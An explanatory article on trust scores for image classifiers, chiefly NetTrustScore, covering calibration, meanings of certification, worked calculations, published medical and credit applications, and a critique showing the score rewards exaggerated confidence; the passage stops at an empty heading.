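# What Trust Scores for Image Classifiers Can and Cannot Certify

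## What a trust score is and what it means to certify a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Most current image classifiers are deep neural networks, programs with many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training on example pictures rather than from rules written by a programmer. A trust score is any number offered as a summary of how far people can rely on a classifier or on one of its answers. The nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues (2018) rates single answers by comparing a picture's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the closest other class. NetTrustScore grades a whole network with one number. Three researchers at the University of Waterloo introduced it in 2020, with regulators in mind as readers of that number.

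### From pixels to a confidence of 0.92

Suppose a hospital runs a chest X-ray through a classifier and the screen shows "pneumonia, 0.92". The program receives the X-ray as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, explain in their overview of proof methods for neural networks. The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A formula named softmax then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_m$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

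$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^m e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 3.0 for "pneumonia" and 0.56 for "no pneumonia", softmax gives 0.92 and 0.08. The classifier returns the label with the larger number, and that number is its confidence.

The formula divides a total of 1 among the listed labels whatever the picture shows, so even a knee X-ray would get some mixture of scores for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The formula doesn't tie a score of 0.92 to how often such answers are right. Measuring that requires pictures with known answers.

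### Test sets and the numbers people compute from them

A labelled test set is a collection of pictures, each paired with the answer treated as correct. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, adds in its glossary of AI terms that developers must never show test data to the algorithm during training. The answers come from a reference standard, which the FDA defines there as the best available method for establishing the true state of what is being examined. For pneumonia, that might be a panel of radiologists.

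Even the best available labeling method can leave doubt about the correct label. Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that physicians may disagree about the same image, and software that extracts labels from written radiology reports adds its own errors. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) accounts for the disagreement by defining the correct target for an image as the probability that a randomly selected expert would choose each label. If seven in ten radiologists read an X-ray as pneumonia, the right confidence on this view is 0.7, and 0.92 is too high even though most of them chose pneumonia.

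In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show pneumonia according to the reference standard. The prevalence, or share of positive cases, is 10%.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the image | 80 | 45 |
| Classifier passes the image | 20 | 855 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 93.5%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%), and specificity is the share of negative cases that it passes (855 of 900, or 95%). A program that never flagged anything would reach 90% accuracy on these images with a sensitivity of zero. The share of flagged patients who have pneumonia also depends on prevalence. It is 64% in the table, but would be only about 14% at a prevalence of 1% with the same sensitivity and specificity. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review in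 a related field, warns for this reason against relying on a single metric, and many of the studies it covers did not report enough to fill in the four cells. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since set minimum reporting criteria for such studies in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

None of these measures uses the 0.92. Calibration does: it is the agreement between confidence and frequency. If a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, in the FDA's example, then about 20 of every 100 such patients have it. For the top answer of a classifier, with $\hat Y$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat C$ the confidence, the condition is

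$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

This is a fairly weak demand. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) contrasts it with complete calibration, which requires the probabilities of all the labels to be right, not only the largest. Neural networks often fail even the weak version, usually by being overconfident. Penso attributes this partly to training, which can keep pushing the stated probabilities towards extremes that fit only the training pictures, without a matching loss in accuracy. The failure is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This error often exceeds 10% for modern networks on standard benchmarks, according to *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*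 (2025). The same paper describes a limit that no recalibration removes. If 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right, calibration is perfect at that level, but it doesn't show which 30% are wrong.

Under selective prediction, a hospital's classifier answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a physician reads the remaining images. This works if the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence answers, which is a different property from calibration. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report a case where the classifier with the worse calibration was better at giving its errors low confidence. They trained two small networks on images of single cells from cervical smears and compared the better one with an ensemble that averages the probabilities of both. They found no significant difference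 in accuracy, and the ensemble had the worse calibration error, 0.034 against 0.025. But when they sorted the answers from most to least confident, the ensemble's first error came after 72.8% of the images and the single network's after 18.3%. Those percentages each depend on one image, so they could change considerably in a dataset of only 917. The error rate averaged over all possible thresholds is steadier evidence, and the ensemble's was about half the single network's and lower in all five splits of the data.

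Those cell images also illustrate distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was tested on and the data it receives in use. Nearly three quarters of the images show abnormal cells, while the vast majority of slides in a screening programme are negative. Shift can also develop over time, as patients, diseases and methods of data collection change. The FDA's glossary calls this data drift.

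### Trust and trustworthiness

In an example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a radiologist who sees 90% confidence beside a malignant finding may relax the follow-up. The radiologist's readiness to do so is trust, which is different from the classifier's trustworthiness. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists largely agree that trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on. Both depend on the task. A classifier might be trustworthy for pneumonia in adults at one hospital but not for pneumonia in children at another.

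*In AI We Trust?* (2019) adopts the most widely used definition of trust in studies of people and machines, which is an attitude about whether an agent will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A person can trust an agent too much or too little. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) stresses that users' trust does not automatically follow from a system's trustworthiness, partly because people also respond to the organisations behind it.

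"Trust score" is a slightly unfortunate name in this vocabulary, because NetTrustScore doesn't measure any user's attitude. It averages the confidence of a network's right answers together with one minus the confidence of its wrong ones. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020) do appeal to attitudes when they argue for the formula in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*. They imagine an all-knowing judge who watches someone answer questions, and they assume that the judge trusts the person less for a confident wrong answer or a hesitant right one. They cite psychological experiments in which participants thought less well of overconfident people after learning how those people had performed. These experiments are reasonable evidence about how people judge one another, but weaker evidence about which errors do harm in a clinic, where a missed pneumonia and a false alarm can have very different consequences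 at the same confidence.

### Three meanings of "certify"

Software verification researchers use "certification" for a mathematical proof about a model's output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the word for provable guarantees on individual decisions, and they motivate it with a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changed a network's answer from "red light" to "green light". The property to prove is local robustness. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a bound $\epsilon$, the network must return $y$ for every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A proof for the pneumonia X-ray would mean that no change to the pixels within the bound could change the label. For a new patient, $y$ is not yet known, so the proof can establish only that the network's answer is stable, and that answer may still be wrong.

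A certificate can also be a statistical statement that allows failures up to a stated rate, such as "with 95% confidence, this classifier misses fewer than one pneumonia in ten among adults at hospitals of this kind." Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, want this kind of statement at the centre of European AI regulation; Doms works for TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company. They first ask for a definition of the application precise enough that an outside engineer would know how to draw random cases from it, down to the X-ray machine's specification and how patients are positioned. A risk analysis then sets the minimum performance, and the test uses fresh, independent random samples. They reject an official, fixed test set because once certificates depend on a known set, nobody can rule out that information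 about it has leaked into training. Conformal prediction, which Penso treats alongside calibration, yields a related statement. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, provided that the cases used to set it up and the later ones come from the same source.

Sources disagree about how far proof can replace testing, but much of the disagreement comes from considering different properties to prove. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) repeats the old rule that tests can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence, and adds that verification can supply that proof for traditional systems but not for AI. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, however, survey algorithms that prove properties of neural networks. An algorithm can check the formula "the label stays the same within distance $\epsilon$", but no one has a formula for "this lung has pneumonia",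 which is a large part of why developers train a network to detect it. Nessler and colleagues take a similar view. They allow for verification where someone can write a formal specification, and hold that full functional proofs for deep networks are out of reach.

In commerce and law, certifying a product means deciding whether it meets specific requirements. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product does so, and distinguishes it from testing, which only determines a characteristic. An accuracy of 93.5% is a test result, and it can support a certificate only after someone has specified what accuracy the product needs and for which use. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) therefore discusses which requirements to specify before it discusses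 the procedures a third party should follow. Where the law requires permission before a product goes into use, a public authority decides whether to grant it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of a manufacturer who must satisfy the European Aviation Safety Agency.

The FDA approves, clears or authorises medical devices rather than certifying them, and it warns consumers that the phrase "FDA Certified" on a seller's website may be there to mislead them. It does certify mammography facilities, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A US clinic can therefore display a genuine FDA certificate for its mammography facility, but a similar-looking certificate for the software that reads the images would be fake.

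The three meanings connect in practice. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes TÜV Austria's approach to certification, in which mathematical proofs and statistical analysis are the tools for guarantees, and an independent third party confirms that the product complies. The certificate is then a judgement based on evidence from proofs and tests.

### What the authors of NetTrustScore hoped for

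Wong and colleagues describe their metrics as "by no means perfect" and hope to move the discussion towards better ones that would guide practitioners and regulators in "producing, deploying, and certifying deep learning solutions". They wanted numbers that a person could interpret and that took little enough computation to update regularly, so that an operator could notice when changing data had made a network unreliable. *Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), a companion paper from the same month, names healthcare, finance and security as the areas where this matters most, because the law regulates automated decisions there. *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (Wong, Hryniowski and Wang, 2020), which followed two months later, applies the scores to a network that predicts credit card default and presents them as an addition to existing certification processes.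 All three researchers also held positions at the company DarwinAI.

The World Economic Forum (2025) describes audits of skin cancer software that use the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. It presents these audits as part of a route to medical AI that "regulators can approve". *AI Assessment in Practice* reports on a scheme that researchers and a certification company are developing to certify the trustworthiness of AI systems.

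Wong and colleagues do not specify which kind of certification they mean. NetTrustScore is not a proof, and they set no pass mark and give no margin of error for the scores. The most sensible reading is probably that a trust score could be one piece of evidence for an authority to consider.

For the pneumonia classifier, that would require several things. The 0.92 has to be informative about whether the patient is ill. The formula that averages such confidences into a score has to give higher scores to behaviour that protects patients, and the test set has to be large enough to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. The hospital's patients and scanners have to resemble the test set for as long as the software is in use. Even if all these conditions hold, the authority that decides whether the product may be sold for a stated purpose may have asked for something else entirely.

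## How NetTrustScore and its related measures are calculated

NetTrustScore starts with a score between 0 and 1 for each answer a network gives on a test set. Averaging these scores within each label, and then across labels, gives one number for the network. The related measures summarise the same scores in more detail.

### A mark for one answer

Wong and colleagues wanted to grade a whole network, which they thought earlier measures did not do. Uncertainty estimates do not reflect whether a network's answers are right, and the nearest-neighbour trust score needs many distance calculations to rate a single answer.

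Wong and colleagues built it on the thought experiment with the all-knowing judge, who trusts people less for confident wrong answers and for hesitant right ones. They support these two assumptions mainly with a 2019 experiment by the psychologist E. R. Tenney and colleagues. Participants avoided overconfident people as collaborators, particularly after false claims, and rated cautious people less positively than more confident ones. In two earlier studies led by Tenney, confident people who turned out to be wrong became less believable. These results support the idea that trust falls in both cases, but they don't establish by how much, so Wong and colleagues chose the exact formula themselves.

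The formula gives the question-answer trust of an answer $y$ to a picture $x$ whose correct label is $z$. With $C(y\mid x)$ for the network's confidence in its answer,

$$Q_z(x,y)=\begin{cases}C(y\mid x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } y=z\\[2pt] \bigl(1-C(y\mid x)\bigr)^{\beta} & \text{if } y\neq z.\end{cases}$$

With both exponents at 1, a prediction of pneumonia with 0.92 confidence scores 0.92 if the patient has pneumonia and 0.08 otherwise. An exponent above 1 lowers the score, and one below 1 raises it. Wong and colleagues use 1 for both but suggest a larger $\beta$ for clinical decision support, to penalise overconfidence more heavily.

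Somewhat oddly, a larger $\beta$ takes far more off the score of a less confident wrong answer than off that of a confident one, because the confident one's score is already near zero. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 lowers the score of a wrong answer at confidence 0.55 from 0.45 to about 0.20, and that of a wrong answer at 0.92 from 0.08 to about 0.006.

With two labels and both exponents at 1, question-answer trust is always the probability that the network gave to the correct label, because the two probabilities sum to 1. With more labels, a wrong answer instead scores the combined probability of all the labels that the network did not choose. If a network picks one label out of many at confidence 0.3, the score is 0.3 when that label is right and 0.7 when it is wrong.

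### From four X-rays to one score

Suppose the pneumonia classifier reads four X-rays, with both exponents at 1.

| X-ray | Correct label | Classifier's answer | Confidence | Question-answer trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | No pneumonia | No pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | No pneumonia | Pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.15 |

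The trust spectrum is the list of average marks, one for each label. Wong and colleagues write it with integrals, but on a finite test set with $n_z$ pictures of label $z$ it is a plain average:

$$T_M(z)=\frac{1}{n_z}\sum_{i:\,z_i=z}Q_i .$$

For "pneumonia" the average is 0.92, from a single X-ray. For "no pneumonia" it is (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.567. NetTrustScore is the weighted average of these coefficients,

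$$T_M=\sum_z P(z)\,T_M(z),$$

where $P(z)$ is the probability that label $z$ occurs. One X-ray in four shows pneumonia, so the score is 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.567, or 0.655, which is also the simple average of the four marks.

*Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every label the same weight. The four X-rays then score 0.743, because the one correct pneumonia case counts for half. The two versions give the same score when a test set has the same number of pictures for each label, but medical test sets often don't.

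Authors also differ on how to group the answers. Wong and colleagues describe grouping the questions that receive a given answer, although their symbol $z$ stands for the correct label. Hryniowski and colleagues use similar words, but in an example they group the pictures whose correct label is "monitor". Grouping the four X-rays by the classifier's answer would give 0.535 for "pneumonia" and 0.775 for "no pneumonia". The two groupings differ much as sensitivity differs from the share of flagged patients who are ill, so a low coefficient means something different under each.

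A trust density shows how the marks for one label spread out. Wong and colleagues place a small bell curve at each mark and average the curves:

$$F(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(q-Q_i)^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad h=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

They reflect any part of the curve that extends past 0 or 1 back into the range. With 100 pictures, the width $h$ is 0.05, which is narrow enough to separate a cluster of confident errors from one of low-confidence correct answers. With the three "no pneumonia" X-rays, $h$ would be 0.29, and the curve would show little detail.

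Hryniowski and colleagues added two measures. One is the trust matrix, which has a cell for every pair of correct label and given answer. Each cell holds the average mark for that pair. For the X-rays, the average is 0.775 for correct "no pneumonia" answers and 0.15 for false alarms, and the cell for missed pneumonia is empty. The matrix shows how confident a network was when it mistook one label for another, but not how often it did so, and a cell's average can come from a single picture.

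Their conditional trust densities split a density into a curve for right answers and a curve for wrong ones. They scale each by its share of the answers, so the two add up to the original:

$$F(Q_z)=P(y=z)\,F(Q_z\mid y=z)+P(y\neq z)\,F(Q_z\mid y\neq z).$$

### Four networks on 2,500 photographs

Wong and colleagues tested the measures in 2020 on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection of labelled pictures. They compared four networks in common use at the time. ResNet-50 is the largest, and the other three are compact designs. They used the softmax output as the confidence and set both exponents to 1.

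| Network | Parameters (millions) | Right answers | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.65 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.29 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.32 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 3.26 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |

The last column follows from the three before it. If every picture counts equally, $a$ is the accuracy, and $\bar C_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar C_{\text{wrong}}$ are the mean confidences, then

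$$T_M=a\,\bar C_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,(1-\bar C_{\text{wrong}}).$$

For ResNet-50 this gives 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 = 0.671 + 0.106 = 0.777. The published score is 0.776, and rounding of the inputs explains the difference. The same sum reproduces the other three scores to three decimals. So NetTrustScore with exponents of 1 contains no information beyond accuracy and two average confidences.

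The formula also explains ResNet-50's lead over MobileNet-V2. ResNet-50 gave 6.9 percentage points more right answers but scored only 3.7 points higher, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its greater confidence when wrong. That greater confidence when wrong did lower its score by about 1.8 points. Its higher confidence on right answers added 3.2 points, more than the 2.3 points added by the extra right answers, counted at MobileNet-V2's confidences.

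NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as accuracy does, but the scores are closer together. MobileNet-V1 trails ResNet-50 by 11 points in accuracy and by 6.3 in NetTrustScore, and Wong and colleagues conclude that the compact networks are "quite comparable" in trustworthiness. The scores are closer partly because of the formula. These networks' wrong answers still scored between 0.435 and 0.507 on average, so replacing one with a typical right answer adds less than 0.5.

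### Screens, monitors and teapots

All four networks had very low trust spectrum coefficients for "screen" and "monitor". The coefficients for "teapot" were generally high but varied a lot between networks. The Next Web (2020) told readers they could trust ResNet-50 to detect teapots and school buses, but not screens and monitors. That treats a ranking of labels as a judgment about which ones to trust, but Wong and colleagues had not said how high a coefficient must be to be good enough.

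Hryniowski and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as overcautious when right and overconfident when wrong on pictures of the class "monitor". In the conditional densities for this class, the right answers cluster around the middle of the trust scale, which means the network was only moderately confident in them. The wrong answers form two clusters, one that largely overlaps with the right answers and one close to zero, where the network was nearly fully confident. Very high confidence was therefore often a sign of error for these pictures.

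The labels may be partly responsible for the low scores. A photograph of a computer monitor usually shows a screen too, but a confident answer of "screen" scores close to zero if the correct label is "monitor". The spectrum and the density can't distinguish low scores caused by a bad network from those caused by a bad pair of labels, although someone who looked at the pictures in the low cluster probably could.

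The densities also show differences between networks that the spectrum does not. For "hammer", MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 had almost identical coefficients, but MobileNet-V2's marks were concentrated near both ends of the scale, while ShuffleNet-V2's were nearer the middle.

In the trust matrices, Hryniowski and colleagues identified confident confusions between "table lamp" and "cellphone" for MobileNet-V2, and between "street sign" and "switch" for ResNet-50. They suggest collecting more data for such pairs. Other errors, such as ResNet-50's confusion of "laptop" and "water bottle", scored high because the networks made them with low confidence. Wrong answers scored 0.507 on average for MobileNet-V2 and 0.435 for ResNet-50. Hryniowski and colleagues consider MobileNet-V2's higher score an advantage, since a person or a second program can catch low-confidence errors more easily. A hospital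 that sends low-confidence images to a physician might reasonably care more about the score for wrong answers than about the overall score.

### A network that predicts credit card default

The credit study by Wong and colleagues used client records instead of images. They trained a small network on 30,000 records from a Taiwanese dataset, each with 23 variables, to predict whether a client would default. The network, which wasn't meant to be the best possible predictor, had an accuracy of 0.709 and a NetTrustScore of 0.618. The average mark was 0.734 for right answers and 0.335 for wrong ones.

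These marks are weak evidence for their interpretation that the network is "quite overconfident". A mark of 0.335 for wrong answers means a mean confidence of 0.665 on those answers. Combined with 0.734 for right answers, this gives a mean confidence of about 0.714 over all answers, almost exactly the accuracy. The network therefore wasn't overconfident overall, though it could still be poorly calibrated, since overconfidence at one confidence level can cancel underconfidence at another.

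Wong and colleagues also present the gap between 0.709 and 0.618 as an insight that accuracy alone would miss. But with two labels, such a gap appears even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. A classifier whose confidence is always 0.7 and that is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

For this study, Wong and colleagues introduced demographic trust spectra, which average the marks within groups of clients instead of within labels. They found similar averages for men and women, which they take as evidence of fair behaviour. Clients with a high school education scored 2% below those with a graduate education, and clients aged 50 and over scored 3.6% below those in their twenties. The researchers suggest investigating both gaps.

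That conclusion about gender is too strong. A wrong prediction made with confidence 0.8 scores 0.2, whether it predicts default or no default. Wrongly predicting default might deny a reliable client a credit card, while wrongly predicting no default gives credit to someone who won't repay. If the network made mostly the first error for women and mostly the second for men, the two groups could have identical averages. The trust matrix separates the two errors, but Wong and colleagues report it for all clients together.

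### COVID-19 X-rays

Two papers from 2022, both co-authored by Alexander Wong, apply the score to chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. In *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI*, Ma, Xi and colleagues (2022) compare older network designs with Swin Transformers, which use an attention mechanism to combine information from across an image. They changed the calculation in two ways. They chose a cut-off on separate validation images and rescaled the outputs so that the cut-off fell at 0.5, so their confidence is no longer the network's raw output. They then averaged the marks over only the 200 test images that showed COVID-19.

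| Network | COVID-19 cases missed, of 200 | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 0.923 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11 | 0.922 |
| Swin-B, 200 rounds of training | 10 | 0.963 |
| Swin-B, 30 rounds of training | 16 | 0.943 |
| Swin-T, 50 rounds of training | 19 | 0.954 |

Swin-T missed nearly twice as many COVID-19 cases as ResNet-50 but got a higher trust score. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their view that the Transformer design itself makes a network more trustworthy. But with two labels, each patient's mark is the probability given to the correct label, so this score is just the average rescaled probability of COVID-19 among patients who had it. Swin-T gave high enough probabilities to the 181 cases it found to outweigh the 19 it missed. A hospital screening patients would probably prefer ResNet-50, which missed ten.

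Because healthy patients are left out, the score also doesn't count false alarms. A program that labeled every X-ray "COVID-19" with full confidence would score a perfect 1. The networks in the table produced almost no false alarms, so this didn't distort the comparison, but a reader can't tell that from the trust score alone.

*A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the same method and reports a score of 0.964 for its best network. It compares that network with two earlier COVID-19 networks on precision and sensitivity, but gives no trust scores for the earlier two. Neither paper states what score would be high enough for clinical use. The Transformer paper cites earlier medical uses of the score to show that it is valid, but using a score does not test whether high scores go with better outcomes for patients.

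### Burns and surgical skill

Another group of researchers applied the score to burns and medical training in three studies, all co-authored by Suvranu De and Jack Norfleet. In *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022), Lee, Rahul and colleagues made controlled burns on two dead pigs and trained a network, BurnNet, on 320 ultrasound images of the skin. BurnNet was 99% accurate and had a NetTrustScore of 0.90 when separating one burn depth from the other three. When it classified all four depths separately, accuracy fell to 95% but the score rose to 0.92.

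This is partly due to the weights. In the two-label task, the coefficient was 0.85 for the chosen depth (80 images) and 0.95 for the rest (240 images). The published 0.90 is their equal-weight average. Weighting by the number of images would give 0.925, slightly above the four-label score.

Yanik, Schwaitzberg and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot domain adaptation in video-based assessment of surgical skills*, depart further from the original calculation. Their network rates surgeons from videos after seeing as little as one example of a new task. They report NetTrustScores for "true predictions", which leaves out the wrong answers and reduces the measure to the network's mean confidence when it is right. In robotic suturing, the network sorted surgeons into three skill levels with an accuracy of 0.651, and the NetTrustScores for the three levels ranged from 0.994 to 0.998.

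If the right answers scored about 0.995, they would contribute about 0.65 to a full NetTrustScore. The wrong third of the answers can add at most about 0.23, because the top of three labels always has a confidence of at least one third, so the full score would be roughly between 0.65 and 0.88. Yanik and colleagues nevertheless write that high scores imply that the network can assess skills accurately on unseen data. In knot tying, accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.688, and the scores were lower, between 0.817 and 0.921.

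### The 0.8 threshold

Ainam, Rahul and colleagues (2025), in *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze*, recorded 18 people making 454 attempts to place a breathing tube in a manikin, and trained networks to tell successful attempts from failed ones. They write that for clinicians to accept such a network, it must have NetTrustScores "above 0.8" and marks that cluster towards the high end. They give no reason or source for the 0.8 threshold.

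They also don't specify whether each label's score must exceed 0.8 or only the average. Their network without eye-tracking data scored 0.741 for successful attempts and 0.943 for failed ones. It fails if each label must pass, but its equal-weight average of 0.842 passes. With eye-tracking data, the scores were 0.906 and 0.935, so that network passes either way.

The 0.8 threshold also does not correspond to any fixed error rate. A classifier that is right 81% of the time and fully confident in every answer, including its mistakes, would pass, but one that is always right with a confidence of 0.78 would fail. All four ImageNet networks from 2020 would also fail.

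Bravo-Rocca and colleagues use thresholds to select pictures that look untrustworthy, then retrain image classifiers on them. They track progress with NetTrustScore on labelled pictures, but new pictures arrive without the correct labels it requires, so they pick out the suspicious ones with the nearest-neighbour trust score. For example, their rule flags an answer when its confidence is between 0.65 and 0.95 and its nearest-neighbour score is below 1. A score below 1 means that the picture lies closer to another class than to the predicted one. They don't justify the confidence limits, and they accept every answer above 0.95 as trustworthy, which would let the most confident errors through.

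A threshold for NetTrustScore also can't be applied to other measures with similar names. In *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems* (2026), the trust score is a weighted sum of confidence, low noise, low drift and freshness, and calculating it doesn't require correct labels. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes another weighted sum, for intensive care, with default weights of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16. It discloses that these weights were chosen without outcome data, using placeholder values in place of error rates.

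## What NetTrustScore rewards, and how other confidence measures compare

A developer can raise a network's NetTrustScore without changing any of its answers. Doubling the pneumonia classifier's logits before the softmax step leaves the predicted label the same but raises a confidence of 0.92 to 0.99. Engineers call this rescaling temperature scaling, and they normally use it to shrink the logits of an overconfident network. Enlarging the logits makes a network more confident, which often raises its NetTrustScore.

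### Why overstated confidence pays

Suppose a classifier is right with probability $p$ on a certain kind of X-ray and attaches the confidence $c$ to each answer. With both exponents at 1, a right answer scores $c$ and a wrong one $1-c$, so the expected question-answer trust is

$$pc+(1-p)(1-c)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,c .$$

The expected score is linear in $c$. When $p$ is above one half, it increases with $c$, so $c=1$ maximizes it. At $p=0.8$, a calibrated confidence of 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.80. When $p$ is below one half, the expected score decreases with $c$, so the best choice is the lowest confidence that softmax permits for a top answer.

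A rule for scoring stated probabilities is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. NetTrustScore is not proper because it measures absolute error. Question-answer trust is 1 minus the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With only those two outcomes, one of the extreme guesses, 0 or 1, always minimises the expected absolute error. The Brier score is proper because it uses squared error, which is smallest on average when the guess equals the average outcome, and that average is the true probability $p$ of a right answer. At $p=0.8$, the expected Brier score is 0.16 for a stated 0.8 and 0.20 for a stated 1, and lower is better.

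The two assumptions about the all-knowing judge still hold for each answer taken alone, but the network produces its confidence before anyone knows whether the answer is right. At $p=0.8$, four of every five answers are right on average, and the extra credit on those four outweighs the loss on the wrong one, so exaggerating confidence raises the average score.

### Other exponents

Wong and colleagues let users change the exponents, so one might hope that some other choice makes the rule proper. None does. With exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the expected score is $pc^{\alpha}+(1-p)(1-c)^{\beta}$. For the honest report $c=p$ to be the best one, the slope at that point has to be zero, which requires

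$$\alpha\,p^{\alpha}=\beta\,(1-p)^{\beta}.$$

For any positive exponents, the left side rises and the right side falls as $p$ increases from 0 to 1. The two sides are therefore equal for at most one value of $p$, but a proper rule requires them to be equal for every $p$. Setting both exponents to one half brings the best report closer to $p$, but at $p=0.8$ the best report is still 0.94.

The larger $\beta$ that Wong and colleagues suggest for clinical use makes the problem worse. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.95 to 1 lowers the score by 0.05 when $\beta$ is 1, but by only 0.0025 when $\beta$ is 2. At $p=0.8$, the advantage of reporting a confidence of 1 rather than 0.8 grows from 0.12 to about 0.15. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, does penalise overconfidence heavily. With two labels, its penalty for a wrong answer is $-\ln(1-c)$, which is about 3.0 at a confidence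 of 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99, and has no upper limit.

### The published scores again

A network that gave every answer with a confidence of 1 would score 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its NetTrustScore would equal its accuracy. The table compares each network's accuracy with Wong and colleagues' published score for the four ImageNet networks and the credit network. The mean confidences are calculated from their averages for right and wrong answers.

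| Network | Mean confidence | NetTrustScore | Accuracy, and score if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.808 | 0.776 | 0.756 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.735 | 0.739 | 0.687 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.661 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.645 |
| Credit default | 0.714 | 0.618 | 0.709 |

The credit network's NetTrustScore would rise by 0.091 if it reported full confidence in every prediction, even though it would be no better at predicting who defaults. That increase is larger than the 0.063 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring ImageNet networks.

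Wong and colleagues called the credit network overconfident because its wrong answers scored only 0.335 on average. But with two labels, the chosen label always has a probability of at least one half, so a wrong answer can never score above 0.5. The averages for right and wrong answers are also linked. If a network's mean confidence equals its accuracy $a$, then

$$\bar C_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{a\,(1-\bar C_{\text{right}})}{1-a}.$$

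A network with no overall overconfidence, meaning that its mean confidence equals its accuracy, would have had almost the same low mark. With an accuracy of 0.709 and a mean confidence of 0.734 on right answers, its mean confidence on wrong answers would be 0.648, which gives a mark of 0.352.

ResNet-50, on the other hand, would score lower if its confidence were 1 for every answer. Its right answers would add 0.085 to the score, but its wrong ones would take away 0.106. ResNet-50 chooses among many labels, so its top label can have a confidence of only 0.3. If such answers are right 30% of the time, they score 0.58 on average with a confidence of 0.3 and only 0.30 with a confidence of 1. To raise ResNet-50's score, a developer would have to exaggerate selectively, by raising the confidence of answers that are right more than half the time and lowering the rest. For a two-label classifier,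 setting every confidence to 1 is enough, as long as its answers at every original confidence level are right at least half the time.

Only the ImageNet networks in this table are overconfident, with mean confidence 5 to 8 percentage points above their accuracy, yet all of them score well above the credit network. Much of that difference comes from the number of labels, because a wrong answer can score close to 1 when there are many labels. NetTrustScores from tasks with different numbers of labels are therefore not comparable.

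### A test against the best possible classifier

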